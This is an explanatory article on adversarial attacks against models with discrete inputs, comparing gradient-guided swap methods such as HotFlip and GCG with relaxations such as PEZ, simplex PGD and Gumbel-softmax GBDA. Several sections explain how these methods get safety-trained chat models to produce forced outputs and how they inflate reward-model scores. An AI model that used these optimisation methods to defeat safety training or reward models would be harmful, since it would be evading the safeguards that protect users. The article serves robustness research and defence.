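# Gradient relaxation versus combinatorial search for attacks on discrete inputs

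## Attacks on models with discrete inputs

An adversarial attack changes a machine-learning model's input, usually slightly, so that the output changes in the attacker's favour. The best-known examples involve image classifiers, where noise too faint for a person to notice can change the label. Many models, however, take discrete inputs, such as the words in a sentence or the system calls a program makes. Each position in a discrete input holds one value from a fixed list, with nothing in between, so an attacker can't change that value by a tiny amount.

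Attacking a model with discrete inputs means searching through combinations, and researchers disagree about how to search. Some treat the input as if it were continuous and follow gradients, as they would with an image. Others try the discrete options directly and keep whatever works, and many attacks combine the two methods. The choice of search matters as much to defenders as to attackers, because a failed attack is evidence of robustness only if the attack searched well. The US standards agency NIST (2025) notes that researchers have a history of publishing defences that withstood weak attacks but later failed against stronger ones.

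### Text, malware features and tabular records

Text reaches a model as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (Roth, Gao and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an English-to-German model translating a plea for help, "Save me it's over 100°F". If "100°F" is replaced with "102°F", the German sentence reports a mild 22°C. This kind of replacement is called a *swap*, which changes one position of the input to another allowed value.

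Malware detectors often take a long list of yes-or-no facts about a program as input. *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification* (Grosse, Papernot and colleagues, 2016) uses DREBIN, a collection of more than 120,000 Android apps described by 545,333 features. Each feature is 1 if the app has some property, such as access to the internet, and 0 otherwise. An attacker can add or remove a feature, such as a system call, but can't change it by a fraction.

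Tabular records mix categories with numbers. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (2026) uses nearly 400,000 loan records from the lending platform Lending Club, which include the interest rate as a number and the loan's term, grade and purpose as categories. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (2022) gives a smaller example, a fraud detector whose only inputs are the amount of a transaction and the device that sent it. The amount can change slightly, from $200 to $201, but a change from an Android phone to an iPhone has no intermediate values.

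### How a network reads a category

Neural networks compute with real numbers, so every category needs a numerical code. The simplest is the *one-hot vector*, which has a single 1 marking which of the possible values a position holds. With three device types, Android might be [0, 1, 0] and iPhone [1, 0, 0]. Swapping one category for another then changes two entries, one from 1 to 0 and the other from 0 to 1. Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) count category changes in network traffic records this way in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*. (An on/off feature needs only one entry, so a swap changes only that entry.) The straight-line distance between the one-hot vectors of any two categories is √2. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2025) points out that a category change is therefore always a large jump of fixed size, while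 a much smaller change to a numerical feature can fool the same model.

Language models add a step by using the one-hot vector to pick a row from a table of learned numbers. That row is the token's *embedding*, the vector of real numbers that represents the token inside the network. The rest of the network does ordinary arithmetic, which also works on vectors that belong to no token. Much of the dispute about attack methods is about how far to trust what the network computes from those vectors.

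Attackers choose changes to the input using the *loss*, a number that measures how far the model's output is from a stated label. A *forward pass* runs an input through the network to compute the output and the loss. A single *backward pass* works back through the same arithmetic to compute the *gradient*, which gives, for every number in the input, the rate at which the loss would change if that number moved slightly. Because a swap changes the input by more than a slight amount, the gradient may not predict its effect accurately. Testing each swap directly is exact but takes one forward pass per swap, which Roth and colleagues note is slow on large models.

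This hardly matters for images. Changing a pixel's brightness from 0.50 to 0.51 still gives an image, so the attacker can repeatedly take a small step along the gradient and recompute the gradient at the new image. Stored pixels also take whole-number values, but these are so closely spaced that rounding seldom spoils the attack. The same small step from [0, 1, 0] might lead to [0.1, 0.9, 0], which doesn't represent any device. *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a phishing detector with a binary feature that records whether a web page uses the *mailto* function. Setting this feature to 0.5 may well fool the detector, but it is unclear how anyone could build such a page. The errors can be much cruder. When Silva and colleagues ran HopSkipJumpAttack, a method designed for images, on their traffic records without any correction, it wrote values as high as 247,739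 into columns that may hold only 0 or 1.

### Access, queries and success

The search methods available to an attacker depend on their access to the model. In a *white-box* attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, while in a *black-box* attack they see only the outputs. NIST's definition of white-box access also includes the training data, but the choice of search method depends on access to gradients. With black-box access, some systems return a confidence score for each label, and others return only the label, so the attacker can't tell whether a failed attempt came close.

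A *query* is one evaluation of the attacked model on one input. *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) uses the average number of queries as a proxy for running time. This is sensible when forward passes account for nearly all of the running time. It works less well for comparing different types of attack, because a backward pass also takes compute and yields far more information than a single output.

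The usual measure of results is the *attack success rate*, the share of attempted inputs for which the attack reaches its goal. This rate depends heavily on what counts as success. Ben-Tov and colleagues therefore report a second, stricter rate, which counts an altered record only if it also satisfies the constraints they extracted from the data.

### The problem stated formally

Let x = (x₁, …, xₙ) be the original input, y its correct label, f the model and L the loss. Let A be the set of allowed inputs, and let H(x, x′) be the number of positions at which x and x′ differ, known as the Hamming or L0 distance. The attacker's problem is then:

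maximise L(f(x′), y) over all x′ in A, subject to H(x, x′) ≤ m.

The number m is the *change budget*, the largest number of positions the attacker may alter. In a targeted attack, the attacker instead minimises the loss for one particular wrong label. Lei, Wu and colleagues (2019) state this version, with at most m features changed, in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*. *Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack* (2018) splits the maximisation into two decisions, which k positions to change and what to put there.

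Limiting the number of positions an attacker may change is crude, since some changes cost the attacker far more than others. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* argues that on tabular data the primary constraint should be the attacker's cost. However, limiting the number of changes doesn't require knowing what each one costs, and it makes methods easy to compare.

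Attacks on language models fit the same mould with a different loss. There the attacker picks an output sequence and looks for an input that makes the model produce it. *Claudini* (2026), a study in which AI agents wrote new attack algorithms, gives the standard objective, the *token-forcing loss*. For a target sequence t₁, …, t_T and an attacker-chosen string x, it is the negative log-probability that the model gives to the target:

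L(x) = −Σᵢ log p(tᵢ | context containing x, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁).

Here the attacker wants the loss low. If the model gives each of ten target tokens a probability of one half, the loss is 10 × ln 2, or about 6.9. A loss of zero would mean the model is certain to produce the target. The attacker can usually fill every position of x freely, so the attack is limited by the length of the string instead of a change budget. In *TROPT*, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026) give a more general form that sums the loss over several inputs, so one string has to work in all of them.

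### Why trying everything fails

Since the options are finite, a computer could in principle test them all. Yoo and colleagues count them for word substitution. If a text has W words and each has T possible substitutes, there are T + 1 choices for each word, including keeping it, and so (T + 1)^W combinations. One of these is the original text, which leaves (T + 1)^W − 1 altered texts.

An attacker can check every possible substitution in a short sentence. Lei and colleagues illustrate their method with a sentence about liking to eat lunch in a cafe, in which "like" can become "fancy", "love" or "adore", "lunch" can become "food" or "brunch", and four other words have two or three substitutes each. This gives 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 − 1 = 1,295 altered sentences, which any computer could check. With 20 replaceable words and 10 substitutes for each, there are 11^20 − 1, or about 6.7 × 10^20,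 altered sentences, and checking them all at a million queries per second would take about 21 million years.

A change budget shrinks the space a great deal, though often not enough:

| Search space | Altered inputs |
|---|---|
| 20 words, 10 substitutes each, at most 2 changes | 19,200 |
| The same text, at most 5 changes | about 1.6 billion |
| 545,333 on/off features, exactly 2 changes | about 149 billion |
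| 15 free tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 | about 4 × 10^67 |

Nobody is likely to find an efficient general algorithm either. Lei and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, even for some convex classifiers, which are among the easier functions to optimise when the inputs are continuous. NP-hardness means that a polynomial-time method for solving every instance would also yield one for a huge class of problems for which nobody has found one. The proof concerns the worst case, so it doesn't establish that the networks people actually train are hard to attack, and in practice they often aren't.

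Greedy search makes the best single swap and then looks for the next. This avoids testing an exponential number of combinations, but a single step can still involve many tests. The first step has 200 swaps to test on the 20-word text and about 480,000 on the 15 free tokens, where each test requires a forward pass through a language model. *Towards Efficient and Domain-Agnostic Evasion Attack with High-dimensional Categorical Inputs* (2022) describes greedy search as computationally prohibitive when there are many features and values. *Probabilistic Categorical Adversarial Attack & Adversarial Training* (2022) adds that greedy search usually finds weak adversarial examples because it explores so little of the space. Practical attacks therefore work from a *candidate set*, the swaps an attack considers at one step, and much of their design goes into choosing that set well.

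### A toy model with four features

Four on/off features are enough to compare the approaches by hand. Call them *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, and let all four start at 0. The attacker's gain, which takes the place of the loss, is

F = 0.5a + 0.2b + 0.1c + 1.7bc.

The label changes when the gain reaches 1, and the attacker may change at most two features. The last term adds 1.7 only when *b* and *c* are both on, and F does not depend on *d*. Of the 15 possible altered inputs, 10 fall within the budget, four with one feature on and six with two.

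A neural network that computes F also returns a number for inputs such as *a* = 0.3, which no real object has. Let the network's real-valued version be

G = F − 0.6a(1 − a) + 0.9d(1 − d).

Each extra term is zero whenever its feature is 0 or 1, so G equals F at all 16 valid inputs and differs from F only at points between them. Ordinary training does not rule out such terms because it uses only valid inputs, and two networks that agree on all of those can differ everywhere else.

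### Three approaches

Ben-Tov and Sharif sort the existing methods for text into three families, and the same division works for malware and tabular data. Gradient-guided methods stay at valid inputs and use the gradient there to estimate which swaps will help. These predictions are called flip estimates. *Relaxation* lets each position hold a weighted mixture of values, such as 70% "lunch" and 30% "brunch". Gradient methods can then adjust the weights, and the attacker converts the result back into a valid input. Search by model evaluations alone tests swaps by running the model and keeps the ones that improve the objective, without using the attacked model's gradient.

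Gradient relaxation and combinatorial search differ on four questions: how well a gradient predicts the effect of a swap, which approach finds the better attack with equal compute, how many queries a successful attack needs, and how these answers change in domains with strict rules about which inputs are valid.

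## The case for using gradients to choose each change

With white-box access, a single backward pass roughly predicts the effect of every possible swap, while testing even one swap takes a forward pass. The argument for gradient-guided attacks is that no other way of choosing swaps uses so little compute per swap. The prediction for any one swap may be poor, but the predictions only need to be accurate enough to pick out swaps worth testing.

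### The flip estimate

Suppose position i holds the value u and the attacker is thinking of replacing it with v. Write e_u and e_v for the two embeddings, and g for the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at position i. If the loss were linear near the current input, any small or large move would change it by the gradient times the move. A swap moves one embedding from e_u to e_v and leaves the rest of the input alone, so the flip estimate, the predicted change in loss, is

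g · (e_v − e_u).

The dot means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the results. For an on/off feature that enters the network directly as a number, the estimate for turning the feature on is the derivative, and the estimate for turning it off is minus the derivative.

Suppose each embedding has only two entries. The position holds "lunch", at (1, 0), and the gradient there is (0.3, −0.5). Replacing "lunch" with "food", at (1.2, −0.4), moves the embedding by (0.2, −0.4), so the estimated change in loss is 0.06 + 0.20 = 0.26. Replacing it with "brunch", at (0.4, 0.8), moves the embedding by (−0.6, 0.8), so the estimate is −0.18 − 0.40 = −0.58. An attacker would try "food" to raise the loss or "brunch" to lower it.

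Many attacks use the gradient on the one-hot vector instead. *TAO-Attack* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the chain rule to show that this gives the same ranking. The network computes the embedding at position i as a sum over the vocabulary, Σ o_v e_v, where o is the one-hot vector. Raising o_v slightly adds a small multiple of e_v to the embedding, so the derivative of the loss with respect to o_v is g · e_v. The flip estimate is therefore the one-hot derivative for v minus that for u.

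The subtracted term depends only on the position's current value, so it is the same for every candidate at that position and doesn't change their order. In the example, the one-hot derivatives are 0.56 for "food", −0.28 for "brunch" and 0.30 for the current word, "lunch". Subtracting 0.30 from the first two gives 0.26 and −0.58. The term differs between positions, though, so an attacker who compares swaps at different positions has to keep it.

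Roth and colleagues point out that the estimate relies on the assumptions that the loss is close to linear around the input and that everything else in the input stays fixed. They think that neither assumption probably holds in most cases, but that searches using the estimate usually find an adversarial example anyway.

The toy model from the previous section breaks both assumptions. With all four features off, the gradient of G is −0.1 for *a*, 0.2 for *b*, 0.1 for *c* and 0.9 for *d*. Turning each one on alone actually adds 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 to G. The gradient estimate is exact for *b* and *c*, but it ranks the useless feature *d* first and the best single change, *a*, last. It also doesn't show that turning on *b* and *c* together adds far more than the sum of their separate effects.

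### What a gradient costs

According to *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (2026), a survey of the mathematician Yurii Nesterov's work on optimisation, computing a gradient takes the same amount of computation as evaluating the function, up to a constant factor, however large the number of inputs n is. Until the 1980s, the survey says, the "obvious" answer was that it took n times as much. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) puts the constant factor at often about 4 to 5, though computing the gradient may also need more memory. An attacker limited to forward passes could approximate the gradient by nudging each of the n input numbers in turn, but this takes n + 1 evaluations.

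An attack on a language model with 20 free positions and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens can make 20 × 32,000 = 640,000 single swaps, counting the 20 that put back the current token. Testing them all takes 640,000 queries. One backward pass scores them all, and if that pass takes as much compute as five queries, it uses 1/128,000 of the compute needed to test every swap.

The attacker still has to turn the gradient into scores, with one dot product for each token at each position. This takes little compute. Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) note in *AutoPrompt* that it requires as many multiplications as the model's output layer, which already compares each position with the whole vocabulary. A larger vocabulary increases the gradient's advantage over exhaustive testing, because each extra token adds one dot product per position to the estimate but a whole forward pass per position to the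 exhaustive test.

### HotFlip and beam search

*Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016) uses an early version of this idea to attack a classifier of movie reviews. The algorithm computes the gradient at a word, then replaces it with the dictionary word whose embedding differs from the current one in the directions that best match the gradient's signs, ignoring the sizes of the differences. It repeats this for other words until the label changes.

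*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) kept the sizes of the gradient's entries. Its attack changes characters in news articles to fool a classifier that sorts them into four topics. It represents a flip as a vector with −1 at the old character and 1 at the new one, and estimates the flip's effect from the rate at which the loss changes along that vector. It treats insertions and deletions as runs of flips, since every later character in the word shifts by one place. It divides each estimate by the vector's norm so that long runs don't score higher just because they contain more flips.

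To make several changes, the attack flips one character, recomputes the gradient at the altered text and adds up the estimates. A *beam search* keeps the b best partial solutions at each step, while a greedy search keeps only one. For r changes, a gradient-guided beam search takes on the order of b × r forward passes and as many backward passes. For a 200-character text, an alphabet of 70, 20 changes and a beam of 10, that is about 200 passes of each kind. A beam search that tested every flip exactly would need about 2.8 million forward passes.

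Ebrahimi and colleagues used a beam of 10 and allowed changes to 10% of the characters. The attack succeeded on more than 90% of texts, even when they counted only errors that the classifier made with at least 0.9 confidence. Greedy search was less effective, especially at producing such confident errors.

This can happen in the toy model. If the attacker changes each feature at most once, greedy search turns on *d*, which has the highest estimate, then *b*, and ends with a gain of only 0.2. A beam search of width two also keeps the input with *b* on. For that input, the estimate for *c* rises to 1.8, and turning on *c* as well brings the gain to 2.0, twice what the attacker needs.

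HotFlip also beat a greedy black-box attack that tried random character changes, but that attack was a weak baseline. We can't infer from this comparison how well an exact search over the same flips would have done.

Fast attacks also help defenders, because adversarial training needs many adversarial examples throughout training. To save time, Ebrahimi and colleagues computed one gradient per text and made all the best flips at once. Training on these examples reduced the full attack's success rate from 98.16% to 69.32%. Training with noise added to the embeddings reduced it only to 87.43%, and training on random character changes to 95.63%.

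### Testing a shortlist

HotFlip chooses flips only by their estimated effect on the loss, so one bad estimate can make it choose a bad flip. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, checked the best estimates against the true loss. They wanted short strings that cause the same error in front of any text in a dataset, so they averaged the gradient over a batch of texts. At each position in the string, they took the k tokens with the best estimates, ran the model with each one, and kept those with the lowest true loss.

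Testing several candidates greatly improved the results. With 20 candidates per position, a three-word string cut a sentiment classifier's accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. A wider beam added little against classifiers once the attack tested its candidates, though it helped substantially against systems that answer questions about a passage. Wallace and colleagues also tried taking small continuous steps and moving to the nearest real embedding after each, but the flip estimate converged faster.

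The estimate can also help find inputs that make a model work well. Shin and colleagues used almost the same search to look for prompts that bring out what a language model learned in training, such as how to tell whether a review is favourable. Their method builds the shortlist on one batch of examples and tests it on another, which should weed out tokens that suit only the first batch. Building the shortlist takes about one forward and one backward pass, and testing it takes k forward passes. On movie reviews, the language model RoBERTa reached 91.4% accuracy with the resulting prompt, against 85.2% with a prompt written by hand.

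Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, changed the point at which the attacker takes the gradient. Their algorithm, ARCA, updates one position at a time. It fills that position with m random tokens r₁, …, r_m, computes the gradient g(r_j) for each, and scores a candidate v by the average

(1/m) Σⱼ g(r_j) · e_v.

The method then tests the highest-scoring candidates exactly. Jones and colleagues conjecture that averaging makes the estimate less noisy and more accurate across the whole vocabulary, since an estimate made at a single token is less accurate for tokens farther away. The m gradients fit in one batch, so the attacker still runs one backward pass, although a larger one.

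To test this, they looked for prompts that make GPT-2, an early language model, produce particular three-token outputs. Among the outputs that at least one method produced, ARCA succeeded 58% of the time and AutoPrompt's search 29%. They credit the averaging for the difference.

ARCA can also search for a prompt and an output together. The gradient at an output token reflects how that token affects later tokens but not how likely the token itself is, so it is zero for the last output token. ARCA therefore reads the missing probabilities directly from a forward pass, which gives them for the whole vocabulary at once.

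### Greedy Coordinate Gradient

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, went back to the gradient at the current input and changed how the attack spends its tests. The method is called Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG. The attacker wants a low token-forcing loss, and one step goes as follows:

1. Run the current string forward and backward once to get the gradient on every one-hot entry.
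2. At each position, list the k tokens with the most negative gradients.
3. Draw B swaps at random, each time picking a position and then a token from its list.
4. Run the model on all B altered strings and compute their exact losses.
5. Adopt the string with the lowest loss and start again.

Zou and colleagues used 20 positions, k = 256, B = 512 and 500 iterations. With these settings, the lists hold 20 × 256 = 5,120 swaps, less than 1% of the 640,000 possible, and each iteration tests at most a tenth of the 5,120 on the model. Step 5 doesn't require an improvement on the current string, so the loss can go up from one iteration to the next.

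The main difference from AutoPrompt is in step 3. AutoPrompt picks one position in advance and runs all its tests there, while GCG spreads them over the whole string. Zou and colleagues found that this had a surprisingly large effect. They gave each method 512 tests per step to make a model output an exact target string. GCG succeeded on 88% of the strings with the chat model Vicuna-7B, and AutoPrompt on 25%. With Llama-2-7B-Chat the figures were 57% and 3%. A likely reason is that many positions have no good swap at a given moment, and AutoPrompt wastes the whole step when it picks one of them.

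The flip estimate also makes it easy to attack several prompts with one string. The total loss is the sum of the losses on each prompt, so the attacker can add up the prompts' gradients before building the lists. The same works for several models if they share a vocabulary. Each prompt and each model still needs its own passes.

### GCG as a hybrid

GCG uses the gradient only to decide which swaps to test, then chooses among them by their true loss. In that sense it is already a hybrid of gradient methods and direct search. A bad gradient estimate can waste a test or keep a good swap from being tested, but it can't make the attack choose a swap that tested worse than another.

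On the toy model, a shortlist of two is enough. With everything off, *d* and *b* have the highest estimates. Testing them gives gains of 0 and 0.2, so the attacker turns on *b*. The next shortlist is *c* and *d*, and turning on *c* brings the gain to 2.0. This success is partly luck, because a wrong estimate kept *a* off the first shortlist. If the attacker had tested all four features at the start, *a* would have won with a gain of 0.5, and the best second change would have brought the gain only to 0.7.

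Statisticians split the work the same way when they sample from discrete distributions. The sampler in *Oops I Took A Gradient* (2021) uses a first-order estimate to propose which coordinate to change, then accepts or rejects the change with the standard Metropolis–Hastings rule, which uses the exact probabilities. Poor estimates can slow such a sampler, but they don't bias its results.

If the gradient only has to produce a decent shortlist, an approximate gradient should do. Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, tested this by replacing GCG's backward pass with a linear formula that predicts the gradient from the model's internal activations. In runs of 25 steps on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests for testing safety training, the attack worked about as well as before:

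| Model | Success with exact gradient | Success with predicted gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49.4% | 50.9% |
| Llama-2-7B | 17.2% | 19.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 5.0% | 4.4% |

The differences are within the margin of error. Ciosek and colleagues also tried random strings, which did much worse on Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-2-7B. But they didn't test the random strings against the loss or improve them step by step, so this comparison can't separate the value of the gradient from the value of the search.

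### Where the compute goes

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) calculates that a full GCG run with these settings requires 500 × 512 = 256,000 evaluations. Testing all 640,000 swaps at each of the 500 steps would require 320 million. The full GCG run therefore uses less than half as many evaluations as a single step of exhaustive greedy search.

Still, 256,000 evaluations is a lot, and nearly all of them test candidates. If computing a gradient takes as much arithmetic as five evaluations, it accounts for about 1% of the arithmetic in a step. But counting passes is only a rough guide to running time, and the gradient's share of that can be much larger. Ciosek and colleagues completed 1.5 to 3 times as many attacks per second without the backward pass, so the backward pass had been taking between a third and two thirds of the time.

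The obvious way to save compute is to test fewer candidates per step. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System to Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (2025), which uses a GCG-style attack on files, finds that more tests per step help only up to a point, and attributes this to the gradient already identifying the crucial changes. Xu and colleagues prefer to improve the shortlist, since the dot product can rank a distant token above one that lies closer to the direction the gradient indicates.

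The gradient may also contribute less to GCG's success than the name suggests. *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation* (2024) describes an improved version of GCG that needs about half as many loss queries as the original to reach the same success rate on Vicuna-7B. Even when the improved attack drew its swaps at random, without using the gradient, it outperformed the original GCG by about 30%.

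## The case for continuous relaxation

GCG runs the model on hundreds of altered strings at each step to choose a single token change. The argument for relaxation is that this makes poor use of the gradient. One backward pass gives a direction for every token at every position. An attacker could therefore shift all the positions slightly at once, repeat this many times without testing swaps, and convert the result into a valid input only at the end.

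Changing all the positions together can also reveal combinations that single swaps miss. In the toy model, the gradient with everything off did not show how well *b* and *c* work together. If the attacker instead sets all four features to 0.5, which amounts to two changes on average, the same as the budget, the gradient is 0.5 for *a*, 1.05 for *b*, 0.95 for *c* and 0 for *d*. Because *c* is half on, the gradient for *b* includes half of their joint effect, and the two highest values now belong to the best pair. This result depends on the starting point, however. With all four features at 0.2, *b* and *d* tie for the highest value at 0.54.

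### Free embeddings and PEZ

In the simplest relaxation, the attacker treats the embedding at each position as a free vector, follows the gradient, and finally replaces each vector with the nearest real token's embedding. *Hard Prompts Made Easy* (Wen, Jain et al., 2023) cites earlier evidence that this last step badly damages a well-optimised set of vectors. Making the replacement after every gradient step can stall the search instead. If the other tokens are far away, no single step gets close enough to one of them, so each replacement undoes the step before it.

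Their own method, PEZ, keeps the free vectors but measures the gradient at real tokens. Each step goes as follows:

1. Find the real token nearest to each free vector.
2. Run the model forward and backward on those real tokens.
3. Apply the resulting gradient to the free vectors, and carry them over to the next step.

Suppose two tokens have one-dimensional embeddings, 0 and 1, and each step moves the vector by 0.2 towards 1. An attack that projects to the nearest token after every step repeatedly moves from 0 to 0.2 and back to 0. PEZ keeps the unprojected vector between steps, so it moves to 0.2, 0.4 and then 0.6, where the nearest token is the one at 1.

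PEZ never feeds the network a mixture, so it uses the same gradient as the flip estimate. But it adds up many gradients before changing a token, and it can change several tokens in one step. This helps in the toy model. With a step size of 0.1 and features that switch on at 0.5, *d* soon switches on, but the gradient then reverses and switches it off again. Meanwhile, *b* rises slowly and switches on after about 25 steps, which raises the gradient for *c* from 0.1 to 1.8. Within 30 steps, the rounded input has only *b* and *c* on.

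Wen and colleagues used PEZ to find text prompts that reproduce a given image. They optimised each prompt using CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image, and then gave the prompt to an image generator. On one collection of images, the images generated from eight-token PEZ prompts scored 0.697 for similarity to the originals. A tool that draws on a large bank of hand-collected phrases scored 0.707 with about 77 tokens, but only 0.539 with eight. PEZ can therefore find good discrete text, but this task is easier than an attack in one respect, because many different prompts describe an image reasonably well. Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2024) write in *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent* that PEZ and other early relaxations had negligible success against language models with safety training.

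### Weights on the simplex

Geisler and colleagues let each position hold a non-negative weight for every token in the vocabulary, with the weights adding up to 1. The set of all such weight vectors is the *probability simplex*, and its corners are the one-hot vectors. The network receives the weighted average of the token embeddings.

The attack is a version of projected gradient descent, or PGD, the standard attack on image classifiers. At each step, it does the following:

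1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to all the weights, and take a step that lowers the loss.
2. Move each position's weights to the nearest point on the simplex.
3. Adjust the weights towards a target level of spread.
4. Take the token with the largest weight at each position, and run the model on the resulting string.
5. Keep this string if it has the lowest loss so far.

The projection in step 2 subtracts the same number from every weight and sets any negative results to zero. If a gradient step produces (0.9, 0.5, −0.2), subtracting 0.2 gives (0.7, 0.3, −0.4), and setting the negative weight to zero gives (0.7, 0.3, 0). Many tokens get a weight of exactly zero. In one run on the model Falcon-7B-Instruct, the attack narrowed about 65,000 possible tokens per position to about 10.

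Step 3 controls the spread of the weights p through their Gini index, 1 − Σp². The index is 0 for a one-hot vector, 0.32 for (0.8, 0.2, 0) and 0.42 for (0.7, 0.3, 0). Geisler and colleagues call this step an entropy projection and use it to limit the error that mixtures introduce. They also let the attack add and remove positions gradually, so its string can change length.

They compared PGD with GCG and with GBDA, an earlier relaxation that draws random tokens, on the chat model Vicuna-7B:

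| Attack | Success after 60 seconds per prompt | Steps per second |
|---|---|---|
| PGD on the simplex | 87% | 28.2 |
| GCG | 83% | 0.3 |
| GBDA | 40% | 29.3 |

PGD takes about 94 steps in the time GCG takes for one, because each PGD step needs only one backward pass and two forward passes. Geisler and colleagues report that PGD matched GCG's results with as little as a tenth of the compute.

This comparison favours PGD in some ways. PGD ran on 25 prompts in parallel, with the time divided between them, and its settings were chosen from 128 random trials on the same model. Memory limits also reduced GCG to 256 candidates per step from the usual 512. Twice as many settings were tried for GBDA, though, so the gap between the two relaxations is harder to attribute to tuning.

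The entropy projection seems to account for little of that gap. Without it, the average loss rose from 0.078 to 0.085, and removing the variable length as well raised it to 0.092, with standard errors of about 0.01. Geisler and colleagues attribute most of the improvement over GBDA to the choice of relaxation.

*Reward Under Attack* (2026) reports uneven results from optimising weights on the simplex to inflate the scores of process reward models, which grade the steps in a piece of reasoning. With 100 added tokens, the attack raised one model's average score from 0.237 to 0.954, but it lowered the score of a model from the Qwen family from 0.658 to 0.437. The Qwen model may be robust, or the optimisation may have failed.

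### Learned distributions and Gumbel-softmax

The weights can also serve as probabilities. The attacker then looks for a distribution over inputs and draws valid inputs from it, picking the token at each position i independently with probabilities π_i. The aim is to maximize the average loss of the drawn inputs, or to minimize it in a targeted attack.

A random draw blocks the gradient, because a small change in the probabilities usually leaves the drawn token unchanged. Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, start from a known trick for drawing a category. For each value v, draw a random number u_v between 0 and 1 and set g_v = −log(−log u_v), which is called Gumbel noise. The value with the largest log π_v + g_v is then v with probability exactly π_v. Jang and colleagues replace "take the largest" with a smooth formula:

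y_v = exp((log π_v + g_v)/τ) / Σ_w exp((log π_w + g_w)/τ).

The result y is a vector of weights that add up to 1, and the gradient can pass through it to the probabilities. The temperature τ sets how close y is to one-hot. Suppose "lunch", "food" and "brunch" have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the noise happens to be 0.2, 1.1 and −0.3. "Food" then wins the draw, and the formula gives:

| Temperature | "lunch" | "food" | "brunch" |
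|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.00 |

At a low temperature the network receives something close to a real token, but the gradients vary widely from draw to draw. Raising the temperature steadies the gradients, but they then describe the network's behaviour on mixtures. *A Review of the Gumbel-max Trick and its Extensions* (2021) explains that the gradient is unbiased for the average loss over the smooth samples but biased for the average loss over real draws. Jang and colleagues start with a high temperature and gradually lower it. They also give a *straight-through* version, which feeds the network the one-hot vector but computes the gradient as if it had received the smooth one. This removes mixtures from the forward pass, but the gradient is still approximate.

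Wang, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Knowing When to Stop*, used Gumbel-softmax to find inputs that make a German-to-English translation model produce extremely long translations. For each of 100 sentences, they picked 30%, 50% or 100% of the positions at random and ran 800 gradient steps on the token probabilities at those positions. One altered sentence of about ten words made the model repeat the word "names" for hundreds of tokens. As a baseline, they translated a million randomly altered sentences at each setting and found 79, 11 and 3 translations longer than 100 tokens, respectively. By contrast, 10% of the gradient attack's attempts produced translations that long when it could change every position. Random search is a weak baseline, however, because it doesn't use the results of earlier attempts.

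### GBDA

Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, applied the same idea to text classifiers. Their attack, GBDA, starts with a distribution that strongly favours the original text. It then takes 100 gradient steps with 10 Gumbel-softmax samples each, so it runs the model forward and backward on 1,000 inputs. Finally, it draws up to 100 real texts from the distribution, stopping when one fools the model.

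A continuous objective also makes it easy to add other goals. GBDA, the attack by Guo and colleagues, adds one term that penalises text to which a language model assigns low probability and another that penalises changes in meaning. Attacks that search over word swaps usually enforce such requirements with fixed rules, such as a list of synonyms. In one example, GBDA changed the predicted label of a sentence pair by replacing "camel" with "animal".

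In tests on 1,000 texts per task, GBDA cut the accuracy of BERT, Google's widely used language model, from 95.1% to 2.5% on AG News (news topics), from 97.3% to 4.7% on Yelp (restaurant and business reviews) and from 93.0% to 3.0% on IMDB (film reviews). It cut GPT-2's accuracy from 94.8% to 6.6% on AG News and from 97.8% to 2.9% on Yelp.

The learned distribution can also attack a second model whose gradients the attacker doesn't have. Guo and colleagues optimised on GPT-2, then drew up to 1,000 texts and tried them on BERT, which only had to return a label. They compared this with BERT-Attack and TextFooler, two word-substitution attacks that need BERT's confidence scores. Each cell gives BERT's remaining accuracy and the average number of queries to BERT:

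| Data set | GBDA, optimised on GPT-2 | BERT-Attack | TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 8.8%, 107 queries | 10.6%, 213 | 12.6%, 357 |
| Yelp | 2.6%, 43 queries | 5.1%, 273 | 6.6%, 743 |
| IMDB | 8.5%, 116 queries | 11.4%, 454 | 13.6%, 1,134 |

These counts cover queries to BERT but leave out the 1,000 forward and backward passes on GPT-2, so they don't measure total compute. Guo and colleagues report a running time of 20 seconds per text, about the same as BERT-Attack. On MNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, GBDA lowered accuracy more than BERT-Attack did but needed more queries.

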